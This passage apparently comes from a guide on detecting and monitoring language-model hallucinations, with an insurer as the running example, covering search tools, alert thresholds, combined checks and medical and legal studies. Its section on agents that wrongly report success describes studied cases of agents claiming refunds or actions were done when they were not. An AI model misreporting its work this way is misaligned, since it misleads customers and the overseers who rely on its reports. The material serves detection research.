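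The second safeguard is to test the suspected weakness on new questions. If the insurer suspects that the model makes more errors about claims abroad, staff can write new questions about them and compare the error rate with that for new questions on other subjects. Repeating the old questions would only show whether the model repeats its mistakes. Repantis and colleagues accept a pattern only if the new questions show a difference in the same direction of at least 10 percentage points. In one of their tests, Claude Haiku 4.5 had to find a contract's renewal code in a set of tables. Over all 160 questions, it failed on 65% of those that needed three lookups and 7.5% of those that needed one. In several failures, it gave a code from an intermediate step. The difference was 67 percentage points on the first half of the questions and 48 on the second, so even a real weakness can look smaller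 when tested again.

The team's own method, JANUS, sets its threshold by shuffling the properties among the questions and measuring how large a difference arises by chance. With the same check on fresh questions, JANUS and Benjamini–Hochberg confirmed the same patterns, but JANUS was more prone to false alarms. On LongBench data shuffled so that no real pattern remained, it confirmed at least one pattern in 8.5% of runs, compared with 1.4% for Benjamini–Hochberg. An operator can therefore use Benjamini–Hochberg, the standard correction.

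Both safeguards make real weaknesses easier to miss. In simulations with about 150 questions, JANUS confirmed a real difference of 10 points only 3% to 4% of the time. It reached 80% only when the difference was about 37 points. A single ordinary test needs about 290 questions in each group to have an 80% chance of distinguishing an error rate of 30% from one of 20%. Testing a few groups that matter to customers, with many questions each, therefore makes more sense than testing dozens of small ones.

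### Searching for weak areas

Sorting existing questions can only reveal weaknesses that those questions happen to touch. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *PROBELLM*, present a tool that writes new questions and uses the results to decide what to ask next. It starts from an existing question set and chooses between two kinds of search at each step:

- Macro search looks for new weak areas. The program picks a typical question from each topic it has covered so far, and asks a language model for a question on a different topic.
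- Micro search stays close to one question and changes a name or detail. If an assistant gives the wrong deadline for reporting a theft in Spain, the next questions might ask about Portugal or about a lost phone.

GPT-5.2 writes the questions, establishes the answers with web searches and Python programs, and judges the replies of the model under test. To choose which question to build on, ProbeLLM gives each candidate the score

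$$\frac{E}{N}+\beta\sqrt{\frac{\ln N_{\text{parent}}}{N}}.$$

Here $N$ is the number of times the program has built on the question, $E$ is how many of those attempts produced a failure, and $N_{\text{parent}}$ is $N$ for the question one level up. The first term favors questions that have led to failures, and the second favors questions that the program has hardly explored. Suppose $\beta=0.5$ and $N_{\text{parent}}=12$. A question with 6 failures in 10 attempts scores $0.6+0.25=0.85$, while one with 1 failure in 2 attempts scores $0.5+0.56=1.06$. The program chooses the second question, despite its lower failure rate, because it has been tried only twice.

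Huang and colleagues tested ProbeLLM on 12 models with five starting sets. The models failed between 31% (GPT-oss-20b) and 90% (Llama 3.1 8B) of the questions it generated. These figures measure how well the search finds failures and are much higher than the error rates users would see. With Llama 3.1 8B, 71% to 90% of ProbeLLM's questions produced a failure, compared with 38% to 67% for AutoDetect, an earlier tool. Each question cost less than 10 cents on average.

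ProbeLLM then has a language model describe each error, and groups the failures by comparing the questions and error descriptions together. Grouping by topic alone would put an arithmetic slip and a misread question together if both concerned finance. To name a group, the language model receives a prompt with some typical failures and some at the edge of the group, each next to a similar question that the tested model got right. This helps to avoid a name like "finance questions" when the tested model fails only on those that involve compound interest.

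ProbeLLM found 10 to 19 groups of failures for each of four models, where the existing question sets had revealed 2 to 6. Across the 12 models, the number of groups rose with the error rate, with a correlation of 0.864 (1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship). This is weak evidence that weaker models fail in more different ways, which is how Huang and colleagues interpret it. The average group size was similar, between 11 and 14 failures, for all four models for which they report it, and if the size hardly varies, a model with more failures will automatically have more groups. The share of failures that fitted no group ranged from 32% for Grok 4.1 Fast to 51% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

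A search of this kind shows that a weakness exists but not how often customers encounter it. If the insurer's assistant fails on 75% of questions about antique clocks, but only 1 customer in 10,000 asks about them, the weakness causes less than one wrong answer per 10,000 customers. A topic with a 15% error rate that comes up in 10% of conversations causes 150. The operator should therefore multiply each group's error rate by its share of live questions.

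The search also has diminishing returns. Arbuzov, Mosbacker and colleagues (2026), in *The Architecture of Errors*, argue that a system with fixed tasks, documents and users has a short list of recurring failure types. In one example they cite, two types of error made up 86% of the failures of 14 models on a set of programming tasks. They assume that the number of types found grows at most with the logarithm of the number of failures examined. At the rate they consider cautious, finding five more types takes about 15 times as many failures, and ten more takes about 220 times as many. Logarithmic growth is a planning assumption based on the final counts of published error lists, and nobody has yet measured how such a list grows within one system. An operator can check it by counting the new types in each further batch of 100 failures.

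### Using human labels efficiently

People often have to decide which errors belong together. For example, GPT-5 wrongly placed Montreal further north than London. The model may tend to rank colder places as further north, but someone has to look through other errors to see which fit this pattern.

Zhang, Wald and colleagues (2025), in *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models*, reduce this work by letting a program choose which cases a person should label. After the person has labelled a few cases, the program trains a classifier to predict which others belong to the group. It then shows the person the cases where the classifier is least sure, and retrains it with the new labels. Labelling a case that the classifier gives a 50% chance of belonging to the group does more to locate the group's boundary than labelling one it gives 99%.

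The experiment used online comments that people had labelled for toxicity, and did not involve hallucinations. For a group of comments defined by disagreement among readers, the best classifier reached 85.8% accuracy with 250 of the 12,504 available labels (2%). For several groups, using 2% to 10% of the labels gave results close to using all of them. Classifiers needed only a few hundred labels for groups with recognisable vocabulary, such as comments about women or Christians, but hardly improved with fewer than 1,000 for some groups defined by readers' reactions. Hallucinations may be more like the groups defined by reactions, since a false deadline and a true one use the same words. An operator should compare the method with random selection on its own model's errors before relying on it.

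### Telling people about the weak areas

An operator who knows where a model fails can warn its users. Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, use two measures to decide which groups of questions deserve a warning. Coverage is the group's share of all the model's errors, and the error ratio is the group's wrong answers divided by its right ones. If an assistant makes 100 errors, and the group "claims abroad" has 20 wrong answers and 30 right ones, its coverage is 20% and its error ratio is 0.67. A group with low coverage is hardly worth remembering, and a warning about a group with a low error ratio would mostly make people distrust correct answers.

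The researchers chose a minimum error ratio of 0.5, so a group of questions counted only if the model got at least a third of them wrong. A hospital might set a lower minimum. On a set of school mathematics problems sorted by skill, GPT-3.5-turbo had five such groups, which contained 38% of its errors. GPT-4o had one, which contained 11% of its errors. As models improve, there may be fewer broad weaknesses to warn people about.

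Stringham and colleagues then tested whether automatic methods could rediscover these known groups from the individual answers. A judge model rated how well each description matched the real pattern, from 1 (no match) to 5 (perfect). The simplest method was to give GPT-4o all the wrong answers and ask what they had in common. Its average ratings ranged from 2.9 to 4.5 across models and question sets. A method that first grouped similar questions never averaged above 3.25. The researchers consider a 4 good enough to teach, but found that descriptions rated 3 often leave out something important. The rating also ignores false patterns, so a method that found every real weakness and invented ten more would still get full marks, which is another reason to test each pattern on fresh questions.

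To test whether warnings help, the team asked 20 people whether they would use GPT-3.5-turbo for each of 20 questions. The team then gave them descriptions of the model's strengths and weaknesses, and they judged the same questions again. Eighteen of the 20 became better at predicting when the model would fail. An earlier experiment by Mozannar and colleagues had found no benefit from the same descriptions, but it measured whether people answered more questions correctly with the model's help. Someone may know that a model is unreliable on a question and still be unable to answer it alone.

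The warnings did not help with every subject. For obscure facts about the world, the share of correct predictions rose from 13% to 87%, but for moral scenarios it fell from 64% to 12%. Participants seem to have applied some descriptions to the wrong questions, so an operator who writes a warning should include a few examples of questions that it does not cover. No comparison group judged the questions twice without teaching, so practice may explain part of the improvement.

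### Warning signs in the question

Some features of a question predict errors before the model has answered. A live service can use them to decide which questions need a document search or a more thorough check.

**Rare subjects.** The theory of Kalai and colleagues predicts that models make more errors on facts that are rare in the training text. Consistent with this, *Dreaming Up Authors* (2026) found that models hallucinated less about who wrote an academic paper the more often it had been cited. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) measured popularity by Wikipedia page views and found that only 5% of answers about the least popular subjects were right, compared with 52% for the most popular. But errors that build on something the model knows about the subject rose from 1% of answers for the least popular subjects to 14% for the most popular, so a service that checks only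 obscure subjects would miss most of these errors.

Rarity does not predict errors in every task. *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies* (2026) tested models on matching medical terms to their official codes and found almost no correlation (−0.04) between how common a concept was and how often models invented a code for it. The study measured each concept's frequency in the study's dataset, which may differ from its frequency in training text. Models may also have trouble recalling arbitrary codes, even for common conditions.

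**False premises.** A question can assume something untrue, such as that an insurer sells a policy add-on it has never offered. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) put 110 questions with false premises to a language model that runs on users' own devices. The model made up an answer to 69% of them (95% interval: 60% to 77%), but declined only 0.7% of ordinary questions. The fabrication rate was 43 percentage points lower for a comparable Gemma model and 56 points lower for a Llama model, so an operator has to measure it for the model in use. These tests are easy to grade, because any answer that describes a made-up add-on must be wrong. The results may also indicate how a model handles real but rare concepts, since models in *PhantomBench* (2026) behaved much the same with those as with invented ones.

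How firmly the user states a premise also affects whether a model accepts it. *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions* (2026) cites earlier work in which models answering health questions agreed with false claims more often when the questions presupposed them more strongly. A test set should therefore include both "Does my policy cover antique clocks?" and "Since my policy covers antique clocks, how do I claim?".

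**Recent facts.** Models do worse on recent facts, even those from before the end of their training data. *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (2026) found that accuracy on current medical guidelines was steadily lower for newer guidelines, with no sharp drop at the cutoff date. In *When Trivia Is Not Trivial* (2026), models also scored lowest on French trivia questions about recent decades, although larger models lost less. However, more of the recent questions were about news and popular culture, which were hard for the models anyway. *LLMLagBench* (2025) found that a single model can have several partial cutoffs, and that the dates companies state differ from those found in tests by months to years. An insurer that changed its rules a year before a model's stated cutoff should still test questions about the change.

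**Numbers.** The 60% error rate for mathematics in AuthenHallu is a poor guide to newer models, which are much better at calculation. But calculation does not help with arbitrary numbers that have to come from a document, such as the amount a customer must pay towards a claim.

Watson, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a Good Query?*, looked for features of wording that go with hallucinations in 369,837 questions. They had GPT-4o answer six paraphrases of each question and sorted the questions into three risk categories by the number of wrong answers. Vague questions had 2.4 times the odds of being in a higher category, so if 20% of clear questions were risky, about 37% of vague ones would be. The odds were 1.8 times as high for questions with complex sentence structure and a third as high for those with a clear, retrievable answer. Containing a name made no difference, and containing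 a presupposition made very little, probably because most presuppositions are true.

These are correlations, and combining different kinds of question can reverse them. Over the whole collection, longer questions carried less risk, but among open-ended questions alone, risk rose with length. An operator should therefore calculate the correlations separately for each kind of task. Watson and colleagues suggest asking the user to clarify a risky question, which would help if a customer with three policies asked "What's the deadline?"

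The way a request is presented can also affect how often a model hallucinates. *Refusing the Impossible* (2026) tested 17 models on programming tasks designed to provoke invented code. Models hallucinated in 43% to 44% of cases when the task read like a question from a person, and the rate was 21 percentage points higher (95% interval 8 to 34) when it read like documentation. The paper suggests that models are less likely to challenge something that sounds already approved. An operator whose staff paste official-looking text into prompts should include that format in the tests.

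A probe can combine many such signs without anyone listing them. *Pre-Generation Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models via Soft-Target Attention Probing* (2026) trains one on a model's activations as it reads the question. The probe learns to predict the chance that the model will answer wrongly, averaged over the answers it might give. A service could then start a document search before the model begins to answer.

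## When should a failed check alert a person?

A check gives each answer a score, and the operator has to decide which scores should alert a person. That decision depends heavily on how rare wrong answers are. Suppose an insurer's assistant gives 10,000 answers a day, 2% of them wrong, and the check has a recall of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 10%. The check flags 160 of the 200 wrong answers, but also 980 of the 9,800 correct ones. Precision is 160/1,140, or 14%, so staff find one error in about seven flags. At three minutes per flag, reading them all takes 57 hours of staff time a day.

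If a share $\pi$ of answers is wrong, and the check has recall $R$ and false-alarm rate $F$, then

$$\text{precision}=\frac{\pi R}{\pi R+(1-\pi)F}.$$

When $\pi$ is small, the false-alarm rate matters much more than recall. Even perfect recall would raise precision only to 17%. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 1% at the same recall leaves 98 false alarms, which raises precision to 62% and reduces reading time to 13 hours. Achieving this requires a better check, because a stricter threshold on the same check would also lower recall. Precision falls as the assistant improves. If only 0.5% of answers were wrong, the better check's precision would be 29%.

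### Setting a threshold from costs

Suppose the score is a reliable probability $p$ that the answer is wrong. Let $C_M$ be the cost of missing an error and $C_F$ the cost of a false alarm. Flagging is worthwhile if $pC_M>(1-p)C_F$, which means

$$p>\frac{C_F}{C_F+C_M}.$$

If a false alarm costs £2 of staff time and a missed error costs £50, the insurer should flag every answer with more than a 3.8% chance of being wrong. This policy costs the least, even though most flags will be false alarms.

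Few checks produce reliable probabilities, however. A semantic entropy of 0.80, for example, does not mean an 80% chance of error. The insurer can instead label a sample of answers, measure recall and the false-alarm rate at several thresholds, and add up the costs. The table shows this calculation for 10,000 answers with 200 errors, at £2 per false alarm.

| Threshold | Recall | False-alarm rate | Daily cost if a miss costs £10 | If it costs £50 | If it costs £500 |
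|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 90% | 20% | £4,120 | £4,920 | £13,920 |
| Medium | 80% | 10% | £2,360 | £3,960 | £21,960 |
| High | 50% | 1% | £1,196 | £5,196 | £50,196 |

Each threshold is the cheapest for one of the three costs, so the insurer could use a high threshold for questions about opening hours and a low one for questions about whether a policy covers an operation.

In *LAAF*, a review of 122 studies on accountability for language models, Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) also recommend using labelled local data to set the threshold, according to how harmful false alarms are relative to missed errors. They want operators to record why they chose it, because the threshold determines how many errors reach people.

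### What to do with a flagged answer

| Response | In a release test | In a live monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Block | Stop the release if an essential question fails or an error rate clearly rises | Refuse to answer where a false answer could do serious harm |
| Withhold and regenerate | Unsuitable, because it hides the fault | Suits errors that vary between samples |
| Add a warning | Unsuitable, because no customer sees the answer | Suits answers that are probably right and easy for the customer to check |
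| Send to review | Have staff read the failures before they decide on the release | Suits costly errors when the customer can wait |
| Log for trend analysis | Compare failures with those of the previous version | Suits weak checks and minor errors |

Staff can tolerate more false alarms from release tests than from live monitors. A 2,000-question test with a 10% false-alarm rate gives them about 200 false alarms to read once per release, while the live monitor above produces 980 every day. Because answers vary from run to run, a single failure should not stop a release unless the question is essential.

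If a service regenerates an answer until one passes the check, a repeated error can eventually get through. Suppose the model words the same false claim differently each time, and the check has an independent 80% chance of catching each version. The chance that at least one of the first three versions passes is $1-0.8^3$, or 49%. A service should therefore allow one or two attempts and then send the question to a person.

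Warnings are easy to add, but experiments have had mixed results on how well they work. *Fakes of Varying Shades* (2024) tested a warning about hallucinations on 419 people. The warning lowered their accuracy ratings for hallucinated text without significantly changing those for genuine text, but it hardly affected their willingness to share either.

*Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) describes a newer experiment with a less encouraging result. Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar gave 477 people false answers from a supposed health assistant, including one that claimed ginger can treat cancer more effectively than chemotherapy. A small warning icon alone did not reduce trust. Trust fell only among people who clicked a button to check the information, and nearly half did so when clicking was optional. Those who chose to click may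 have been more sceptical from the start.

*The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) likewise found that people still relied on wrong chatbot answers when they had fact-checking tools. Some users always checked and others never did. A warning with a link to the relevant policy paragraph will therefore help some customers, but the insurer should not depend on it to prevent expensive mistakes.

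### Agents that wrongly report success

An agent may tell a customer that it has issued a refund when it has not, and the customer has no reason to complain until the money fails to arrive. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, June 2026) studied this fault, called false success, in 9,876 records of simulated customer service by eight families of models. A program had already compared each final database state with the correct one, and 1,730 tasks had failed.

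Advani sorted the failures by searching the agent's last message for phrases such as "has been processed" or "I cannot". This gave 616 false successes, 753 honest failures and 361 unclear cases. People agreed with the sorting in 91.5% of the 200 cases they read. False successes made up 13% of GPT-5.2's failures and 79% of Qwen3-Max-Thinking's. In its written reasoning, Qwen3-Max-Thinking tended to infer that an action must have worked instead of checking.

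Advani then compared two ways of telling false successes from real ones. The first was a light classifier that counts words and pairs of neighbouring words, gives more weight to distinctive ones, and feeds the results into a set of small decision trees. The second used a judge model to assess from the record whether the agent completed the task. Advani tried five judges with five prompts each, and the table compares the best judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, with the classifier.

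| Share of records flagged | Classifier: recall | Classifier: precision | Judge: recall | Judge: precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 51% | 72% | 6% | 56% |
| 10% | 72% | 50% | 13% | 58% |
| 20% | 89% | 31% | 25% | 55% |

The recall figures overstate the difference between the classifier and the judge. About 7% of the classifier's test records were false successes, compared with about 47% of the judge's. When 47% of records are false successes, a judge that flags 10% of all records can catch at most 21% of the false successes, even if every flag is correct. The classifier's results also correspond to an AUROC of roughly 0.9, but its AUROC on new tasks was 0.83, so the results probably come from a test on tasks that also appeared in its training data. The best judge's AUROC was 0.64, so the gap is smaller but still large.

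The judges did badly partly because confident language influenced them. On a scale from 0 to 1, they rated messages that claimed success as 0.27 to 0.36 less likely to be failures than messages that admitted a problem, regardless of what had happened. This can't be the whole explanation, because the best judge's 0.64 came from a prompt without the closing message, and it still scored 0.61 when Advani removed everything the agent had written. Giving it the full task specification didn't help. The judges apparently had the evidence they needed but failed to use it. All five judges date from 2025 or earlier, so newer models may do better.

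A second test used agents that operate personal apps such as email and music players. The judges saw only the agents' commands, with no confident prose to mislead them, and had to tell false successes from admitted failures. Their best AUROC was 0.54. They tended to treat a long list of commands as a sign of success, even when the agent had only read data. A classifier trained on the commands scored 0.95.

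The classifier needs training on the vocabulary of each business. When Advani trained it on airline records and tested it on retail ones, or the reverse, the AUROC was only 0.67 to 0.70 for the simpler versions. With 50 to 100 labelled examples of each kind from the new field, it rose to between 0.79 and 0.83. The classifier takes about a millisecond per record and a judge about four seconds, so an operator can run the classifier on every record. Where possible, though, a program should look for the refund in the database rather than infer from the agent's words whether it exists.

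### Combining several checks

Different checks catch different errors, so an operator may want to flag an answer if any of them fails. But this also increases false alarms. Four independent checks that each flag 10% of correct answers would together flag $1-0.9^4$, or 34%, of them.

Li, Magesh and Veeravalli (2025), in *Principled Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Multiple Testing*, offer a way to keep the combined rate at a chosen level $\alpha$. The operator first collects $n$ correct answers and runs every check on them. For a new answer, each check's score becomes a p-value:

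$$q=\frac{1+\text{number of the }n\text{ correct answers with a score at least as high}}{1+n}.$$

If 4 of 999 correct answers look at least as suspect as the new one, $q$ is 5/1,000, or 0.005. Converting each check's result to $q$ puts all the checks on the same scale.

The program then sorts the $K$ p-values from smallest to largest and flags the answer if, for any position $j$,

$$q_{(j)}\le\frac{\alpha}{1+\frac12+\cdots+\frac1K}\cdot\frac{j}{K}.$$

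This is a stricter form of the Benjamini–Hochberg correction that also works when the checks are related to one another. The full method lowers the limits slightly further to allow for chance in which correct answers were collected. With four checks and $\alpha=0.10$, the limits are 0.012, 0.024, 0.036 and 0.048. Suppose the p-values are 0.030, 0.032, 0.035 and 0.200. The first two are above their limits, but the third is below 0.036. The program therefore flags the answer because three p-values are moderately low, although none is low enough to trigger a flag alone.

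The researchers combined four measures of disagreement among 20 samples and tested them on four models from 2023 and 2024. At a false-alarm rate of 10%, the combination caught 82% to 91% of the trivia questions that tended to produce hallucinations, and 57% to 71% of such questions about a passage. It did not always beat the best single measure, but it avoided very poor results. With DeepSeek-V2-Lite, for example, similarity of wording caught 73% on the passages and 45% on trivia, while the combination caught 68% on the passages and 91% on trivia.

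These results probably overstate how well the method works. The evaluation counted a question as safe only if at least 18 of the 20 samples matched the stored answer, so questions with varied answers counted as hallucinations almost by definition. The labels also came from word overlap. None of the four measures catches errors that the model repeats consistently across samples, so an insurer would gain more from combining a disagreement measure with a check against its documents.

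The limit on false alarms holds only if the set of correct answers is large enough and resembles live traffic. The researchers considered their 1,000 answers too few for a strong guarantee, so they adjusted the limits by experiment to get a false-alarm rate of 10%. An insurer should likewise measure the combined false-alarm rate on a separate set of correct answers.

### Using cheap checks first

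An expensive check needs to run only on the answers that a cheap check flags. Suppose a small entailment model costs 0.1p per answer, and a claim-by-claim check with searches costs 5p. Running the expensive check on all 10,000 answers would cost £500 a day. If the cheap check has the 80% recall and 10% false-alarm rate from before, it flags 1,140 answers, and the two checks together cost £67 a day.

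Suppose the costly check catches 90% of the wrong answers it receives and flags 10% of the correct ones. Staff then receive 144 real errors and 98 false alarms, so precision rises from 14% to 60%. But overall recall falls to 72%, because the 40 errors that the cheap check missed never reach the costly one. A low threshold therefore makes sense for the cheap check. If its recall is 90% and its false-alarm rate is 20%, the total cost is £117, and staff receive 162 errors and 196 false alarms.

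These calculations assume that the second check's mistakes are independent of the first's. If both checks tend to make mistakes on the same answers, the results will be worse than calculated. Running the second check on a small random sample of the answers that passed the first would help estimate how many errors the first check misses.

The service can also choose a check from features of the question, such as its topic. Cherif reports that such a method cut costs by a factor of about 1.7 with little loss of quality, although only on small models. The insurer could send questions about large claims straight to the costly check.

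### Alerts on trends

A check that is too unreliable to judge individual answers can still show that something has changed. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) argues that monitoring should routinely use sequential alarms, including alarms for changes in hallucination rates.

The CUSUM rule for spotting a hallucination within an answer works here too, with days in place of tokens. Let $x_t$ be the number of flags in an input group on day $t$, and let $k$ be halfway between the normal number and the number that would cause concern. The program keeps the sum

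$$S_t=\max(0,\;S_{t-1}+x_t-k)$$

and alerts someone when it reaches a threshold $h$. Suppose the group "claims abroad" has about 50 answers a day and normally 5 flags, and the insurer wants to know if this rises to 9. Then $k=7$. The insurer sets $h=8$ and replaces its documents after day 4.

| Day | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flags | 4 | 6 | 8 | 5 | 9 | 10 | 8 | 11 |
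| Sum | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 5 | 6 | 10 |

The alert comes on day 8. A rule that required 12 flags in one day would have missed the change. A count of all flags would also have missed it, because a daily total of 1,140 can easily vary by 30 by chance. If the number of questions changes from day to day, the program should make $k$ proportional to that number.

After the rise to 9 flags, the sum grows by 2 a day on average, so an alert takes about $h/2$ days, or four days when $h=8$. Doubling $h$ doubles this delay, but it increases the average time between false alarms much more, because that time grows exponentially with $h$ according to a formula that Itkin uses. If $h=8$ gives one false alarm in 100 days, $h=16$ gives roughly one in 10,000. The difference matters when there are many groups, because 30 groups with one false alarm per 100 days each would together produce one about every three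 days.

The insurer should run these counts even if it has changed nothing, because the company that supplies the model may have changed the model. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes a cheap way to detect such changes. A program regularly sends the same request and compares the probabilities of a single output token. The researchers did this every hour for 189 commercial services over more than four months and found 37 likely changes. Of these, 34 affected models whose weights are public, where a customer might expect the most stability. A changed model may be better or worse, so it makes sense to rerun the release test.

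A rise in flags can also mean that customers are asking harder questions or that the check itself has changed. Whoever receives the alert should therefore begin by labelling a few dozen recent answers from the group.

### The person who receives the flag

Reviewers need more than the answer, because fluent writing can hide errors. Radboud University's *ChatGPT and other AI chatbots*, a page of research news, summarises an experiment in which users rated an eloquent system that gave incorrect information as highly as a curt one that gave correct information. Trained staff may do better than those ordinary users, but a reviewer who sees only a fluent paragraph about theft claims has little reason to doubt the deadline it gives.

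A useful flag shows the suspect claim next to the evidence. For example, it might show "You have 30 days to report the theft" beside the current policy paragraph, which gives 14 days. It should also include the customer's question, the date of the document and whether the customer has already read the answer. If the check found no relevant passage, the flag should include that fact so the reviewer knows to search for one. If the only evidence is that sampled answers disagree, the flag should show those answers.

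Frequent false alarms can lead reviewers to dismiss flags without reading them properly, a problem that hospitals call alert fatigue. At a precision of 14%, a reviewer who rejected every flag would be right 86% of the time. The insurer can test whether reviewers are dismissing real errors by adding answers it knows to be wrong to the queue. If reviewers recognise 60% of these, and the check has a recall of 80%, staff will correct about 48% of all errors.

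When there are more flagged answers than staff can read carefully, staff should start with those where the chance of an error multiplied by its cost is highest. A 10% chance of a £5,000 mistake has an expected cost of £500, while the expected cost of a 60% chance of a £20 mistake is £12. The program can log the rest for trend analysis.

Someone must also have the authority to act on a confirmed error. Chaturvedi and colleagues found that researchers often call for human oversight without specifying who reviews an answer, what evidence they use, and what power they have to overrule the system. The insurer therefore needs to name the people who may correct what a customer has been told, withdraw an outdated document or stop a release, and set a time limit for each action.

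## What have automated checks found in medicine, law, news and software?

Researchers have checked large numbers of model answers in medicine, law, news and software, but people did much of the grading. Published error rates are hard to compare between fields because researchers counted different things, such as statements in a hospital summary, citations in a legal brief or package names in a program.

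### Medicine: clinical notes and the patient's record

*VeriFact* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2025) checks the "brief hospital course", the account of a patient's stay in a discharge summary, against the patient's record. It splits the account into statements and retrieves up to 50 relevant facts from the record for each one. Llama 3.1 70B then classifies each statement as supported, not supported or not addressed by these facts. In one AI-written summary, 27 of 30 statements passed. One that failed attributed the patient's intubation to worsening septic shock, but according to the nursing notes, staff had intubated him for a procedure.

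The test set has 13,290 statements about 100 patients. Three clinicians labelled each statement, which took 1,618 hours in total, and the majority vote became the correct label. The table shows the results for summaries written by a model.

| Unit checked | VeriFact agrees with the correct label | Clinicians agree with each other |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence | 92.7% | 84.7% |
| Single claim | 88.8% | 88.5% |

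VeriFact seems to be roughly as good as one clinician at checking sentences and somewhat worse at checking single claims. Chung and colleagues suggest that it checks facts better than the average clinician, but its column shows agreement with a majority vote, while the clinicians' column shows agreement with one colleague. Agreeing with the vote is easier because it removes many individual mistakes. If each clinician is right with probability $p$ and their mistakes are independent, two of them agree with a probability of about $p^2+(1-p)^2$. For this to equal 88.5%, $p$ must be about 94%, which is higher than VeriFact's 88.8%. The same calculation for sentences gives 92%, about the same as VeriFact.

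VeriFact treats the patient's record as true and complete. If a doctor copied an old misdiagnosis into later notes, VeriFact will count the misdiagnosis as supported. It will also flag true statements that are missing from the record, so a doctor who corrects an AI draft using something the patient said at the bedside could cause a false alarm. On summaries written by doctors, who knew things that were not in the available notes, VeriFact agreed with the clinicians only about 79% of the time, even when the two negative verdicts were counted as one.

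### Counting what a clinical note leaves out

VeriFact checks only what a summary contains, but clinicians find more omissions than hallucinations. Lin, Welch and colleagues (2026), in *OmitEHR*, cite a review of 147 AI-written chart summaries in which clinicians flagged 46 omissions and 5 hallucinations. *Should I and Can I Use AI for Forensic Psychiatry Report Writing?* lists a 2026 study that found omissions in 25 of 100 summaries written by Gemini 2.5 Pro and hallucinations in 2. The difference was smaller in a study of 12,999 sentences described in *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*. Its omission rate was 3.45% and its hallucination rate was 1.47%, but 44% of the hallucinations could have affected the patient's diagnosis or treatment. All three studies used human graders.

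Judge models are poor at finding omissions. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) tested them on consultation notes, which many doctors now have an "AI scribe" draft from a transcript. The researchers could not use doctors' own notes as stored answers, because all 98 they audited from two public collections had at least one material discrepancy with the transcript. Instead, they extracted the facts from the transcripts and made 500 pairs of notes, each with one sound note and one containing a single planted error.

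Eight judge designs scored the flawed note lower in 79% to 94% of pairs when the error was an added or altered fact. When the error was a missing fact, they did so in only 50% to 63% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

Detection improved when the model first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note. A single prompt with these instructions caught 36.9% of the notes with omissions, at a false-alarm rate of 6.2%. A more expensive version with separate steps caught 24.6%, at a false-alarm rate of 2.7%. It also identified the missing fact, so a doctor could quickly confirm or dismiss the flag.

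The team also put 142 consultations through three commercial scribes. The team's own checking system found at least one verified failure in 31.3% of the 565 resulting notes. The figure was 24.8% without invented identity details and dates, which a real patient record would have supplied. Two of the three products described a physical examination in notes of telephone consultations. Two clinicians graded the severity of 32 findings between them, and their grades were always within one step of the system's.

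Lin and colleagues built OmitEHR to find important facts missing from summaries of patients' notes. To teach it which facts are important enough to include, they trained it on 5,000 hospital stays to predict which sentences in the notes the doctor's summary had covered. For a new summary, OmitEHR ranks the sentences in the patient's notes by importance, and a judge model checks whether the summary covers the top 100. OmitEHR then reports any that are missing. This costs 3 to 13 cents per summary.

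Two clinicians reviewed up to ten possible omissions from OmitEHR for each of 25 summaries, without knowing which system had flagged them. At least one clinician confirmed an average of 5.6 omissions per summary, compared with 3.3 when a language model ranked the sentences. They reviewed only the flagged omissions, so nobody knows how many both systems missed. OmitEHR may also learn to ignore important facts that doctors habitually leave out.

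### Medical references

Earlier work in medicine checked references instead of notes. Aljamaan and Malki (2024) proposed the Reference Hallucination Score, which combines faults in six bibliographic details with a rating of the reference's relevance. They gave six chatbots ten medical prompts, each asking for ten references. ChatGPT 3.5 and Bing had the worst score, 11, while the research tools Elicit and SciSpace scored 1. Bard gave no references.

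These chatbots are long out of date, but the kinds of error they made are still instructive. Of 500 references, 169 had a faulty title and 308 did not match the prompt's keywords. So at least 139 irrelevant references had correct titles, and looking up the titles would not have exposed them.

### Law: invented cases and real cases that don't support the point

Looking up a citation can expose an invented case, just as it can an invented research paper, but a person or program has to read a real case to tell whether it supports the lawyer's point.

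LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters sell research tools that search legal databases before they answer. For the Stanford study *Hallucination-Free?* (2024), researchers gave these tools over 200 queries and graded the answers by hand. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it contained incorrect information or falsely claimed that a source supported a statement. Lexis+ AI answered 65% of the queries accurately and hallucinated on 17%. Thomson Reuters' Westlaw tool answered 42% accurately and hallucinated on 33%. LawNext's *In Redo of Its Study, Stanford Finds Westlaw's AI Hallucinates* (2024) mentions longer answers as one reason for the difference.

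These rates are a poor guide to the current products. LLRX's *“Hallucinations” by West & Lexis AI?* points out that the study did not cover Lexis' Protégé, which came out in January 2025, or West's CoCounsel, which came out in August 2025.

A program can look up every citation in a model's answers to measure how often the model invents cases. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, gave 92 requests for legal documents to eight successive ChatGPT models. They looked up more than 8,000 citations in CourtListener, a free collection of court opinions, and in the subscription database Westlaw. They counted a citation as hallucinated if the case did not exist or if its name and reference number belonged to different cases. About 25% of citations from early GPT-3.5 models were hallucinated. The rate fell to 1.23% for GPT-4o in mid-2024, then rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1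 in late 2025. Newer models cite more cases per document, and less famous ones, which makes checking harder.

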